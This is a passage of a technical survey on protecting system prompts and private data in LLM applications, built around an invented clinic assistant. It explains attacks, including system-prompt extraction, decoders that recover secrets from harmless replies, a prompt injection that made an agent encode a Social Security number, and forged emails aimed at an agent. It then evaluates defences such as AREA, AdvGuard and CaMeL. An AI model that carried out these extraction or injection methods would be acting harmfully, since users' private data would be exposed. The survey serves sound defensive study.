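The averages suggest a smaller effect. For Llama 2, *μ* is 0.335 for the request and 0.242 for the warning, and the shares are about 1.54% and 1.39%. If both texts have the same length, the formula gives 1.10 × 1.11, or about 1.2, so the request gets about 20% more attention in total than the warning. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 and 1.6 for Mistral. These averages may hide much larger differences in particular attention heads, but the formula alone doesn't explain why the warning fails.

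It is also uncertain whether attention drift causes compliance, because a model that is about to comply with a request may attend to it more as a result. The researchers' own defence, AREA, provides better evidence. It trains the model's input to draw attention back to the warning, and removing that part of the training weakened the defence on Llama 3.1. This suggests that attention matters, though the training may have changed other things too. Attention drift is a plausible partial explanation, but the evidence comes from three fairly small models.

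### Looking for the prompt in the reply

An application can also check each reply before the user sees it. The simplest check searches for text from the system prompt. Suppose the clinic blocks either its rule's exact wording or any reply that contains both "urgent" and "morning":

| Reply | Reveals the rule? | Exact-text filter | Keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The clinic holds back two slots each morning for urgent cases." | Yes | Blocks | Blocks |
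| "Reception keeps a couple of early appointments for people who can't wait." | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| "La clínica reserva dos citas cada mañana para urgencias." | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| "If it's urgent, please ring reception in the morning." | No | Allows | Blocks |

The paraphrase and the Spanish translation contain none of the text that the filters match. Adding keywords would catch more disclosures but also block more useful replies like the last one.

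Nayan and colleagues measured this gap with a filter that removes prompt text from replies. Across two attacks and four models, the filter reduced exact recovery from 0.73–0.95 to at most 0.19. But the recovered text still scored 0.33 to 0.63 for similarity in meaning to the true prompt, where 1 is the closest match. A developer who looked only at exact matches would greatly overestimate how well the filter works.

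Exact filters suit secrets with a fixed form. In NEVAN, models that translated their instructions kept the code unchanged, so a search for the code would have caught those replies. The same search would miss a code that the model spells out in words or writes backwards.

PromptKeeper uses probabilities instead of matching text. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method calculates a reply's average log-likelihood,

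(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*r*ₜ),

where *T* is the number of tokens and *p*(*r*ₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the *t*-th token. It compares the result with the range for normal replies and, if the difference is large, has the model write a new one. According to Nayan and colleagues, the model writes it with a dummy prompt in place of the real one, so the new reply has no secret instructions to repeat.

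The test works best when normal replies resemble each other. In LeakBench, the ordinary requests were open-ended and the replies varied widely, so PromptKeeper mistook many of the replies for leaks. It cut the leakage score to about 2.5 on two models, but usefulness dropped to 4.0 and 4.5. On Llama 3.1, leakage remained at 5.9. Nayan and colleagues, using other models and attacks, got much better protection from PromptKeeper, with a similarity in meaning of at most 0.22 in every test. The clinic would have to try PromptKeeper on its own conversations, where replies about appointment times may be similar enough for it to work.

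### Looking for an extraction attempt in the questions

AdvGuard, by Nayan and colleagues, checks the user's messages instead of the replies. It doesn't need the prompt or access to the model:

1. A small classifier gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks it above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining message to the most similar earlier message in the session, if the two are similar enough.
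3. Once a group of linked messages reaches 30, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high.
4. If it is, a neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether the user is refining an attack or doing something harmless, such as revising an essay.

In tests that hid attacks among ordinary requests, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack messages and wrongly blocked at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. It added an average of 33 milliseconds per message. When PLeak and a second automated attacker, LeakAgent, could revise their requests after each refusal, exact recovery of the system prompt stayed at or below 0.01.

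These results are good, but many successful attacks may end before AdvGuard has 30 related messages to examine. At least 272 of NEVAN's 300 successful conversations contained only one user message. AdvGuard would have had to stop those with its classifier, which caught 95% or more of the attacks in one set of tests and 69% in another. All the test messages were in English, but many of NEVAN's successes involved another language. An attacker can also divide the work between several accounts, a case the researchers exclude.

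A detector built for prompt injection is poor at catching attempts to extract a system prompt. Yang and colleagues tested one, DataSentinel, on the LeakBench attacks, and it recognised only 38.3%. An attacker can ask a model to repeat text it has seen without trying to override its task.

### Replacing the prompt with vectors

If the prompt's words aren't in the context, the model can't recite them. PromptObfuscation replaces the words with a soft prompt, a series of learned vectors that take the place of token embeddings but don't correspond to readable text. The developer adjusts the vectors until the model answers sample questions much as it did with the original prompt. SysVec is similar but adds its vectors to the model's intermediate layers.

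Both methods nearly eliminated leakage in LeakBench, with scores between 1.1 and 2.0, but usefulness fell to between 4.0 and 5.3. The vectors are trained on a limited number of examples, so they can miss rules that those examples rarely involve. The clinic's vectors might capture the assistant's polite tone, which appears in almost any conversation, but miss the rule for when a parent books for a child.

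Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in three working agents. PromptObfuscation preserved the behaviour of an agent that mostly had to maintain a character's style, did considerably worse with one that had many complex rules, and was unreliable with one that had to search a collection of documents.

### Keeping the words and strengthening the warning

AREA, the researchers' own method, leaves the original prompt in place. It adds a warning with a fixed refusal sentence, then eight learned vectors, and only then the user's message. Training changes just the vectors, which have to minimise

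*λ*ₜ*L*ₜ + *λ*ᵦ*L*ᵦ + *λ*ᵤ*L*ᵤ.

The first term, *L*ₜ, is lower when the first word of the reply gives more attention to the warning than to the user's message. *L*ᵦ is lower when the model is more likely to answer an attack with the refusal sentence. *L*ᵤ measures how much the answers to ordinary questions differ from those of the unprotected application. The *λ* values set the weight of each term.

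The table compares the defences on two of the LeakBench models. "L" is leakage (lower is better) and "U" is usefulness (higher is better).

| Defence | Llama 2: L | Llama 2: U | Llama 3.1: L | Llama 3.1: U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain warning | 4.7 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| False prompt | 5.5 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
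| SysVec | 1.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| AREA | 1.6 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 7.1 |

AREA gives up a little protection for a large gain in usefulness. Training takes about 9 minutes per prompt on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for the two methods that replace the prompt. These figures come from AREA's inventors, who also built the benchmark, so an independent comparison might be less favourable.

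They did test it against attackers who adapt. In the hardest test, a language model kept revising its requests, and the researchers used the true prompt to select the most revealing request. After about 450 requests, the similarity in meaning between the best reply and the prompt reached 0.67, mostly through paraphrases. A real attacker couldn't make that selection without knowing the prompt, but would already have received the revealing replies, and someone who knew part of the clinic's rules might recognise them.

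Giving less weight to *L*ᵤ restored much of the protection but risked reducing usefulness. All three vector methods require control over the model's inputs or internal layers, which a clinic that rents a commercial model usually lacks.

### When secrecy is worth the trouble

Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak* advises developers to use leak-resistant prompts only when absolutely necessary, because the protection can complicate the model's task and make its other work worse. For developers who use them, the guide recommends thorough testing, checks on the output, and regular reviews of prompts and replies. It also recommends leaving out proprietary details the task doesn't need, partly because extra content makes the model less likely to obey the instruction not to leak.

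This seems right for the clinic. If the calendar enforces the rule about urgent slots, the rest of the prompt contains little worth hiding, and a warning or a vector method could only make the assistant worse. Occasional reviews would still help, because someone may later add a rule or a phone number that patients shouldn't see. A company that depends on its prompt might accept a less useful assistant to make copying harder, but it should expect a persistent attacker to learn much of the prompt's contents.

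Sometimes an assistant's answer reveals the secret even though the assistant obeys the instruction not to mention it. Anthropic illustrates its advice with an invented financial assistant that must never mention its formula for a company's earnings. The user supplies revenue of $100 million, cost of goods of $40 million, overheads of $30 million and stock compensation of $5 million, and the assistant answers $35 million. Subtracting cost of goods and overheads from revenue gives $30 million, so the user can see that the formula adds the stock compensation back.

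## What a model gives away while refusing

The invented financial assistant revealed its formula because its answer depended on the formula. A model can also reveal a secret through answers unrelated to it. Fairoze and colleagues call this inadvertent leakage. Their decoders recovered secret numbers from models that had refused every direct request. A filter that searches replies for the secret can't detect this leakage, because the secret doesn't appear in the replies.

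Suppose the clinic's patients use a four-digit PIN to identify themselves by phone. The clinic puts Ana's PIN in the assistant's context with an order never to reveal it. Someone using her chat asks for a list of random numbers, and the assistant writes a list without the PIN. The omission is a small clue, and enough of these clues can identify the PIN.

### The guessing game

Fairoze and colleagues set the attack out as a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the secret. The attacker prepares before the game starts:

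1. The attacker writes many contexts for the same model, each with an invented secret and an order to protect it.
2. The attacker sends ordinary requests with each context and records the replies.
3. The attacker trains a decoder, usually a small language model, to predict the secret from the replies.

The game itself has three more steps:

4. The challenger picks a context with a secret that the attacker doesn't know.
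5. The attacker sends *k* requests, one at a time, and receives a reply to each.
6. The attacker uses the decoder to guess the secret, and wins if the guess is right.

In the simplest version, the secret is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient's record mentions a pregnancy. The best guess is the answer *b* that gives the largest value of

*P*(*r*₁ | *p*₁, *b*) × … × *P*(*r*ₖ | *p*ₖ, *b*),

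where *r*ᵢ is the reply to request *p*ᵢ. Suppose the model ends a reply with a question 30% of the time if the answer is yes and 20% if it is no. One such reply is weak evidence, but ten in a row are about 58 times as likely if the answer is yes.

The attacker sees only text and doesn't need the application's exact system prompt. But the attacker must know which model the application uses, be able to query it freely, and know the length of the secret. The context must also single out one value for protection. If it only contains a general instruction to be discreet, the decoder has nothing to detect.

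Preparation is cheap for short secrets. At August 2026 prices, the full set of queries for two-digit secrets cost $134 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the most effective attack on four-digit secrets cost about $5,000. The attacker pays once and can then use the decoder against many applications built on the same model. The clinic would not see the preparation queries, because they go to the model's provider.

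### Secret numbers in eight models

For each model, Fairoze and colleagues drew 1,000 random secrets of each length and collected ten replies to each of 18 requests. Some requests were for lists of random numbers, and others were for a recipe, a quiz or a short paragraph. They tested the decoders on a tenth of the secrets and reported the best combination of request and decoder.

The decoders recovered single digits perfectly from six of the eight models. They recovered two digits perfectly only from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with four digits recovery fell to 82% for Opus and 44% for Gemini. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits, from Gemini, where chance is 10%. The two resistant models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked some information at one and two digits, but recovery was no better than chance from four digits on.

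The perfect two-digit scores are limited evidence because all 63 values in that test also occurred in training, so the decoder only had to recognise the effects of a number from its training data. The attack is still realistic, since anyone can try all 100 two-digit possibilities in advance. The four-digit result is stronger evidence because only five of its 98 test values had occurred in training.

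Requests for lists of random numbers leaked the most, while open-ended writing and two-turn conversations revealed nothing detectable about two-digit secrets. The clinic could therefore block the requests most useful to an attacker by having its assistant decline to write random numbers, which patients rarely need.

This would not remove every clue. Another test used 178 requests from real chat users and a single-digit secret, and the researchers deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them. A decoder using a numerical summary of each reply's meaning still identified Opus's secret in 61.3% of cases, and one using only reply length identified GPT-5.4's in 41.3%. Decoders trained on shuffled answers did no better than chance. The secret evidently affects more than the numbers a model writes, although this test had only ten possible secrets.

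### Inferring facts about a user

Ana's diagnosis is a fact expressed in words, so a test on stored memories is closer to the clinic's problem. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of facts about one invented person from CIMemories and had it write routine messages. A decoder then guessed whether each of 15 facts had been in the context. For comparison, a second model checked only for explicit mentions.

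The researchers measured advantage, the share of present facts that a method detects minus the share of absent facts that it wrongly reports. The decoder's advantage was 0.319, and the judge's was 0.058. In one example, the model wrote an email about a person's productivity at work. The decoder detected that the context had mentioned the person reading two books on adoption, although the email never mentioned adoption.

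But the decoder made many mistakes, detecting 63.8% of the facts that were present and wrongly reporting 31.9% of those that were absent. When the researchers set it to raise as few false alarms as the judge (2.4%), it detected 14.0% of the facts, compared with the judge's 8.2%. Someone who used it on a single email from the clinic would have a better idea of whether Ana has epilepsy, but couldn't be sure. The test also covered only one user profile and one model.

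These results come from passive attacks, in which the attacker only reads the replies to harmless requests. In a separate, active attack, the researchers used prompt injection to make a personal agent encode a nine-digit Social Security number in its replies. This revealed the first digit in 97.1% of trials with Opus and 88.6% with Gemini. Of the trials that revealed the first digit, 76.5% with Opus and 46.8% with Gemini also revealed the other eight.

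### Hints that need no decoder

Some replies contain hints from which an ordinary reader can guess private information. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes. Its message to the travel coordinator, a contact from work, never mentions diabetes but asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, so the coordinator can guess the condition.

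Their benchmark combines 10 invented people, 10 sensitive attributes and 10 everyday tasks. It counts only cases where the task doesn't require the sensitive records. A second model reads the reply and makes up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers repeat each case without the sensitive records and subtract the result. The table shows how often at least one of five replies gave the attribute away when the assistant had instructions not to overshare.

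| Model | Named the attribute | Let the reader infer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Part of the gap arises because the researchers defined naming narrowly. For diabetes, they searched for "diabetes" and a few variants, so a reply that mentioned insulin counted as a hint. A careful human reviewer would catch many of these replies. More reasoning didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol much, and neither did removing the attribute's name from the records while leaving the details that implied it.

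Many hints came from help the task didn't require. Huang and colleagues suggest that an assistant can ask whether a room has a fridge without mentioning medicine, and get the user's approval before sending anything that might still reveal the condition.

### How avoiding a number reveals it

To explain how a model leaks a number it never writes, Fairoze and colleagues propose suppression. A model with orders to protect a number avoids writing it, even by coincidence, and the decoder detects the gap. They measure suppression as

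1 − *P*(secret) / *P*(chance),

where *P*(secret) is the protected number's share of the numbers of that length that the model writes, and *P*(chance) is the share it would have if the model chose at random. For a two-digit secret, *P*(chance) is 1%. Opus's suppression score of 0.63 therefore means that the protected number made up about 0.37% of its two-digit numbers.

An idealised case shows how this could reveal the secret. Suppose the secret is 42, and the model draws every number uniformly from the other 99 two-digit values, counting 00 to 09. A particular wrong candidate is absent from one draw with probability 98/99, so after *n* draws the expected number of wrong candidates that the attacker still hasn't seen is

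99 × (98/99)ⁿ.

| Numbers drawn | Wrong candidates still unseen, on average |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36 |
| 200 | 13 |
| 300 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 0.6 |

After 200 draws, the attacker has about 14 candidates left, including 42. After 500, 42 is often the only one left. If each reply lists 20 numbers, 500 draws take 25 replies.

Real models don't draw uniformly. They write some numbers often and others rarely, so a missing number may mean nothing. Training helps the decoder account for this by showing it what the model normally writes with each secret.

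Four-digit secrets are much harder to find by elimination. The attacker would need about 97,000 draws to leave an average of 0.6 wrong candidates. Fairoze and colleagues instead asked for 100 numbers, guessed the secret's first digit from them, asked for 100 numbers that began with that digit, and repeated this for the remaining digits. This raised the full-recovery rate on Opus from 44% to 82%, but on Gemini the rate was 23%, compared with 44% for the fixed requests.

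Avoiding only the exact secret can't explain how the decoder found its first digit. Removing one four-digit number from a uniform draw lowers the share that begins with the same digit from 10% to 9.99%, too small a change to detect in 100 numbers. The effect would be even smaller for eight-digit secrets, yet the decoder found the first digit every time with Gemini. The models must also be avoiding numbers that resemble the secret, or changing their replies in some other way.

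### How good the evidence for suppression is

The most direct evidence comes from contexts with several numbers of the same length, only one of which the model had to protect. Decoders recovered the protected two-digit number from Gemini 3.1 Pro in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the context, but recovered the other numbers at about the 1% expected by chance. Gemini never wrote the protected number, and Opus wrote it 2 to 11 times less often than the other numbers.

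In this test, the decoders had not seen the secret values during training, which probably explains part of the drop from the earlier 100%. When the secret was one line in a memory file, surrounded by a biography with other numbers, recovery fell from 37.9% to 2.9% for Opus and from 48.8% to 1.1% for GPT-5.4. Gemini leaked as much as before. Ana's PIN would probably appear in a similar context, so the headline figures may greatly overstate the risk with Opus and GPT-5.4.

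Across the eight models, those that suppressed the number more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This correlation comes mainly from the difference between leaky and resistant models. Among three leaky models alone, it was 0.50, but three models are too few for that to be evidence of a relationship. Opus suppressed the number less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

The wording of the secrecy instruction also mattered. The decoder identified 64% of Opus's digits when the instruction was a long, formal policy, but only 5% when it was a short request to keep the number private. For GPT-5.4 the rate dropped from 62% to 17%, while for Gemini it stayed above 65% with every wording. A stricter instruction can apparently make a secret easier to recover. However, the researchers trained the decoder on only one instruction, so some of the drop may come from testing it on the others.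 An attacker who trained on the short instruction might do better, so the clinic shouldn't assume that a casual instruction is safe.

Training an open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, also increased its leakage. Fairoze and colleagues measured how much uncertainty about a two-digit secret remained after decoding, where 6.64 bits means no leakage and 0 means full recovery. It fell from 2.91 bits for the base model to 1.37 after training to follow instructions and solve problems. This fits the idea that models leak more as they get better at obeying the order. But the base model already leaked a lot, so obedience probably isn't the whole explanation.

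The experiments show that secrets affect harmless replies. Suppression explains part of the effect on numbers in those replies, but it doesn't obviously explain why a secret digit changes the length or meaning of a reply that contains no digits.

### Earlier work on recovering prompts

Researchers had already reconstructed hidden prompts from models' outputs, a task called language model inversion. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) used the probabilities that a model assigns to every possible next token, and recovered 27% of prompts word for word from Llama-2 7B. Many commercial services don't disclose those probabilities.

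*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) describes output2prompt, a program that needs only the model's text. It generates a likely prompt from 64 replies to ordinary requests. On the chat version of the same Llama model, 21.1% of its reconstructions were exact, and their average similarity in meaning to the real prompts was 96.7 out of 100, though such scores tend to be high. In the same test, direct requests for the prompt scored 85.8 and produced no exact matches.

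Zhang and colleagues tried to reconstruct an application's system prompt by asking the application to describe itself, suggest questions and uses, and compare itself with ChatGPT. In a test on real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, another model judged that 65.5% of the reconstructions would probably produce outputs similar to those of the originals. None of the requests looked like an attack, so a detector for extraction attempts would have had little to flag.

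The method can recover only instructions that affect the replies it receives. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that makes the assistant act as a historian until the user types a certain keyword, and as a technologist after that. Without the keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historian role. At the clinic, it would probably reveal that the assistant books, moves and cancels visits, but miss a rule for parents who book for a child.

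Later methods need less or recover more:

- Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, combined probabilities from several steps of a reply. This made exact recovery 2 to 3.5 times more frequent, and in one case raised it from 17% to 60%.
- *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) introduced a method that requires no training and only five replies.
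- *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) reconstructs a user's prompt from one reply and a system prompt from several. It points out that Qwen and DeepSeek publish the weights of models they also offer online, which lets an attacker study the same model closely.
- Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to predict text backwards, from a reply to the prompt before it. It works from a single reply and can propose several prompts that would produce similar text.

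Inversion mostly recovers what a reply is about. Ana's PIN is unrelated to the subject of a reply, so recovering it requires a decoder trained to detect much fainter effects.

### Making replies independent of the secret

If a model's replies had the same probabilities whatever the secret was, the model would satisfy noninterference and the decoder could get no information about the secret from them. Fairoze and colleagues suggest training for this when there are few possible secrets. A model trained this way would write the protected number as often as any other, so Ana's PIN would occasionally appear in a list of random numbers. A word filter would report a leak, although the list would reveal nothing about which number was hers.

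Nobody knows how to extend this training to secrets in ordinary language, because there is no complete list of the values that shouldn't affect the reply. The clinic would also need the model's provider to do the training. Padding or rewriting replies might be simpler, but the researchers didn't test how much that would help.

### Differential privacy for examples

Differential privacy is a weaker requirement than noninterference. It allows replies to depend on private data, but it limits how much any one item can change them. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the standard definition. For two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one item, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

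Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

If *ε* and *δ* are both 0, the item has no effect on the output. If *ε* is 1 and *δ* is 0, including the item can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely. The same limit applies to anything someone later computes from the output, even with a perfect decoder.

Researchers have applied this to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its context. The clinic might include past conversations with other patients to show the assistant how to answer. Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Private PoEtry*, protect such examples as follows:

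1. For each token of the reply, the application runs the model once per example, with the user's question and only that example.
2. It limits every score from each run to a range of width *γ*, so that no example can have a large influence.
3. It adds up the scores for each possible token *i* to get a total *y*ᵢ.
4. It picks the next token at random, with probability proportional to exp(*σy*ᵢ / 2*γ*), and repeats the process.

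Changing one example changes any total by at most *γ*, so it changes a token's probability by a factor of at most *e*^*σ*. These factors multiply over the tokens in a reply. If *σ* is 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 for one token and 148 for 50 tokens. Romijnders and colleagues use a tighter calculation. Lowering *σ* strengthens the protection but makes the choice of tokens more random, which makes the answer worse.

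The method was on average over 30 percentage points more accurate than earlier private methods, some of which call the model hundreds of times or have it write artificial examples first. It still needs a separate run for every example. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods handle only a few examples and their privacy loss grows with the length of the text.

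The formal limits can overstate leakage. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) uses a related guarantee, which limits how well any attack can infer the private data, and reports that measured leakage was about 17% of what its accounting allowed.

These methods could stop the assistant from revealing details of other patients' conversations. They aren't suitable for Ana's own record, because the assistant can't tell her the time of her visit if its reply can barely depend on the record.

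### Limiting the influence of marked words

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, protect particular words in a document. For each new token, their program runs the model once without the sensitive words and once for each group of them, such as names or dates. With a single group, it picks the token from the mixture

*λp*(with the secret) + (1 − *λ*)*p*(without it),

and sets *λ* as high as it can while keeping the mixture within a fixed distance of the run without the secret.

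The researchers had a model paraphrase court judgments. An attacker then tried to pick the true sensitive words from five candidates, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

| What the model used | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| The original document | 62.7% |
| The document with sensitive words removed | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting tested | 29.3% |

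Simply removing the sensitive words gave nearly all of the protection. Text quality was almost the same as with DP-Fusion, although Thareja and colleagues expect DP-Fusion to help more in documents with more sensitive words. The formal guarantee is weak because *ε* ranged from 16 to 66, and even at 16 the definition allows an output to become almost 9 million times as likely. The attack results are therefore better evidence of protection than the guarantee. DP-Fusion also needs extra model runs for each token, and its guarantee doesn't cover sensitive words that the program fails to mark.

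### Keeping the secret out

Removing a secret that the assistant doesn't need takes less work and is more reliable than either of these methods. The clinic's phone system can check Ana's PIN and tell the assistant only whether the check succeeded. The clinic has to build that check, but the assistant's context then contains no PIN for a decoder to recover.

The time of her visit has to stay in the context because the assistant needs it to reschedule her. To protect facts like this, the clinic has to control who can chat with the assistant and who receives its replies.

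## Splitting the work between a planner and a reader of untrusted text

Marking and training make a model less likely to follow instructions in the insurer's email, but the model that reads the email still chooses what to do next. An application can split these two jobs between separate model calls, one that chooses the actions and never receives the email, and another that reads the email and can't act.

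### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed this split for assistants with access to private data and tools. In its example, a user asks an assistant called Marvin to update a to-do list with the action items from Julia's latest email. Marvin has to process the email to do this, but a stranger could send one that tells Marvin to delete all the user's mail.

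The pattern has three parts:

- The planner receives the user's request and a list of tools, and decides which tools to call.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and answers questions about it, but has no tools.
- Ordinary code stores each answer as a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

Marvin's planner can have the quarantined model extract the action items from Julia's email into a variable, then call the to-do tool to add the variable's contents. If the email includes an injection, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only produce text, which ends up on the list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) calls such a variable opaque because the planner can't read it, although the user can.

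The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values passed to them. Willison later discussed the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". A planner can list the right steps without seeing the meeting notes, but anyone who can alter the notes may be able to change which document the assistant sends.

### Plans as code and tags on values

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this weakness in 2025 with CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

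1. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores its answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the values involved and allows or refuses the call.

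For example, one policy lets an assistant change a bank password only if the new password came from the user.

The fixed program provides what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside text can affect which of the plan's branches runs, but it can't add a branch.

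### The plan for the insurer's email

Suppose a receptionist asks the clinic's assistant to answer the insurer's email with the date of Ana's visit. The email is a forgery that also asks for her diagnosis. The planner might write this program:

```
email = read_email(claim_email)
claim = ask_reader("What is the claim number?", email)
date  = get_visit_date(patient)
send_email(to=insurer_address,
           body="Claim " + claim + ": visit on " + date)
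```

The values of `patient` and `insurer_address` come from the clinic's own records.

| Part | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The receptionist's request and descriptions of the tools | Write the program |
| Quarantined model | The email and the question about the claim number | Return an answer |
| Interpreter | The program and every value in it | Call the tools that the program names |

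The request for the diagnosis fails because no line of the program looks it up. The email can't add one, since the planner finished the program before the interpreter opened the email. Even if the email completely fools the quarantined model, that model doesn't have the diagnosis. At worst, it returns a demand for the diagnosis in place of the claim number, and the insurer gets a strange reply.

A false value can still pass through this program. If the forged email contains the number of someone else's claim, the assistant will attach Ana's date to the wrong claim. A policy that accepts only claim numbers from trusted sources would stop this, but it would also block genuine emails, because the number always comes from the insurer. The clinic could instead check the number against its own list of Ana's open claims.

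A false address would do more harm. If the program took the reply address from the email, the forger could supply their own and receive the date while every step ran as planned. CaMeL's tags show that the address came from outside and that the forger isn't among the people who may read the date, so a policy on sending email can block the call.

The planner must also limit what it gives the quarantined model. Suppose it provides both the email and Ana's full record, and asks for a draft reply. The injection and the diagnosis are now in the same context, so the draft may include the diagnosis. The sequence of actions is still the one the receptionist wanted, so only a policy about who may read the record could stop the reply from being sent. The planner can avoid the problem by giving the model only the email and asking a narrow question about it.

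### What AgentDojo tests

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel service. It also has 35 attack goals, such as getting the agent to send someone a malicious link. The attacks are malicious instructions placed in text that the agent's tools return, such as a web page. Pairing every task with every attack goal in the same setting gives 949 cases. Researchers also run the tasks without attacks to measure how useful the agent remains.

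Peters-Gill and colleagues report that, in its original evaluation, CaMeL was much more secure than defences that filter tools or mark untrusted text, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. The loss can be large with a weaker planner. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on the 97 tasks without any attacks, it completed 49. In another 22, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted. Policies accounted for most of the remaining 26 failures.

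### Tasks that depend on what the text says

A planner can't plan some tasks, such as booking whatever tests the letter from Ana's neurologist recommends, without reading the untrusted text. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this a fundamental limitation of strict separation.

Branches can handle some of these tasks. If the neurologist only ever orders one of five tests, the program can ask the quarantined model about each one and book the ones where the answer is yes. But the planner has to include a branch for every possibility in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures of their CaMeL agents on harmless tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Some of these failures were easy to miss. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the rest of the plan used that data as if it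 were correct.

The planner also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, because its program must extract information from results the planner hasn't received. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full descriptions of these formats to their tools. A clinic would have to do the same, but only once for each tool.

### Letting the planner see restricted answers

Jacob and colleagues relax the rule that the planner sees nothing from untrusted text. They let the quarantined model pass the planner whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. None of these can contain an instruction the attacker wrote. The design also limits the length of lists, since a long list of numbers could encode a sentence.

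At the clinic, the quarantined model could classify each email as a request for a visit date, an invoice, medical information or something else. The planner would choose the next step based on the category. Someone who forged an email could get it placed in any of the four categories but couldn't create a fifth, so the clinic would have to make sure that the action for each category is safe even when a stranger triggers it.

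The researchers built three agents this way. One shopped online using product reviews, one arranged meetings by email, and one fixed software bugs described in public reports. Each needed information from untrusted text to choose its actions.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted types | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, restricted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
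| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meetings (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The tests used one fixed injection per agent, so the zeros alone are weak evidence. The stronger reason for confidence is that the permitted data types can't carry the attacker's instructions.

The shopping agent lost nothing because most of what it needed from a review fit into two scores, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. A bug report is harder to reduce to numbers and categories. The quarantined model could pass on the type of bug, the files involved and the line numbers, but not the reporter's explanation of what should happen instead. The researchers also needed a lot of testing to find a set of fields that worked for this agent.

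An attacker can still supply misleading values. A false bug report could direct the agent to the wrong lines, and a fake review could earn a perfect score. The shopping agent uses the median score, which limits the effect of one fake review but not of many. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as separate from prompt injection, but the clinic would have to deal with both.

A yes-or-no answer is the most restricted version of this idea. Willison describes an agent that finds this month's invoices and sends them to the accounting department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and reports only whether it is relevant. Text in a malicious file can cause that file to be sent to accounting, but it can't affect what the sub-agents report about the other files.

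### Writing a branch for every screen

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen normally decides on each click after seeing the result of the last one. Foerster and colleagues kept the planner from seeing the screen and had it write a plan with branches for what might appear. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another quarantined call uses the description to check a condition, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

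This relaxes the assumption that plans are short and mostly linear. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan was fallbacks that didn't run.

The researchers tested the design on 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed all 109 without isolation. With isolation, it completed 28.4% on the first attempt and 56.9% in at least one of five attempts. The lower figure is probably closer to everyday use, since achieving the higher one would require a way to identify the successful attempt.
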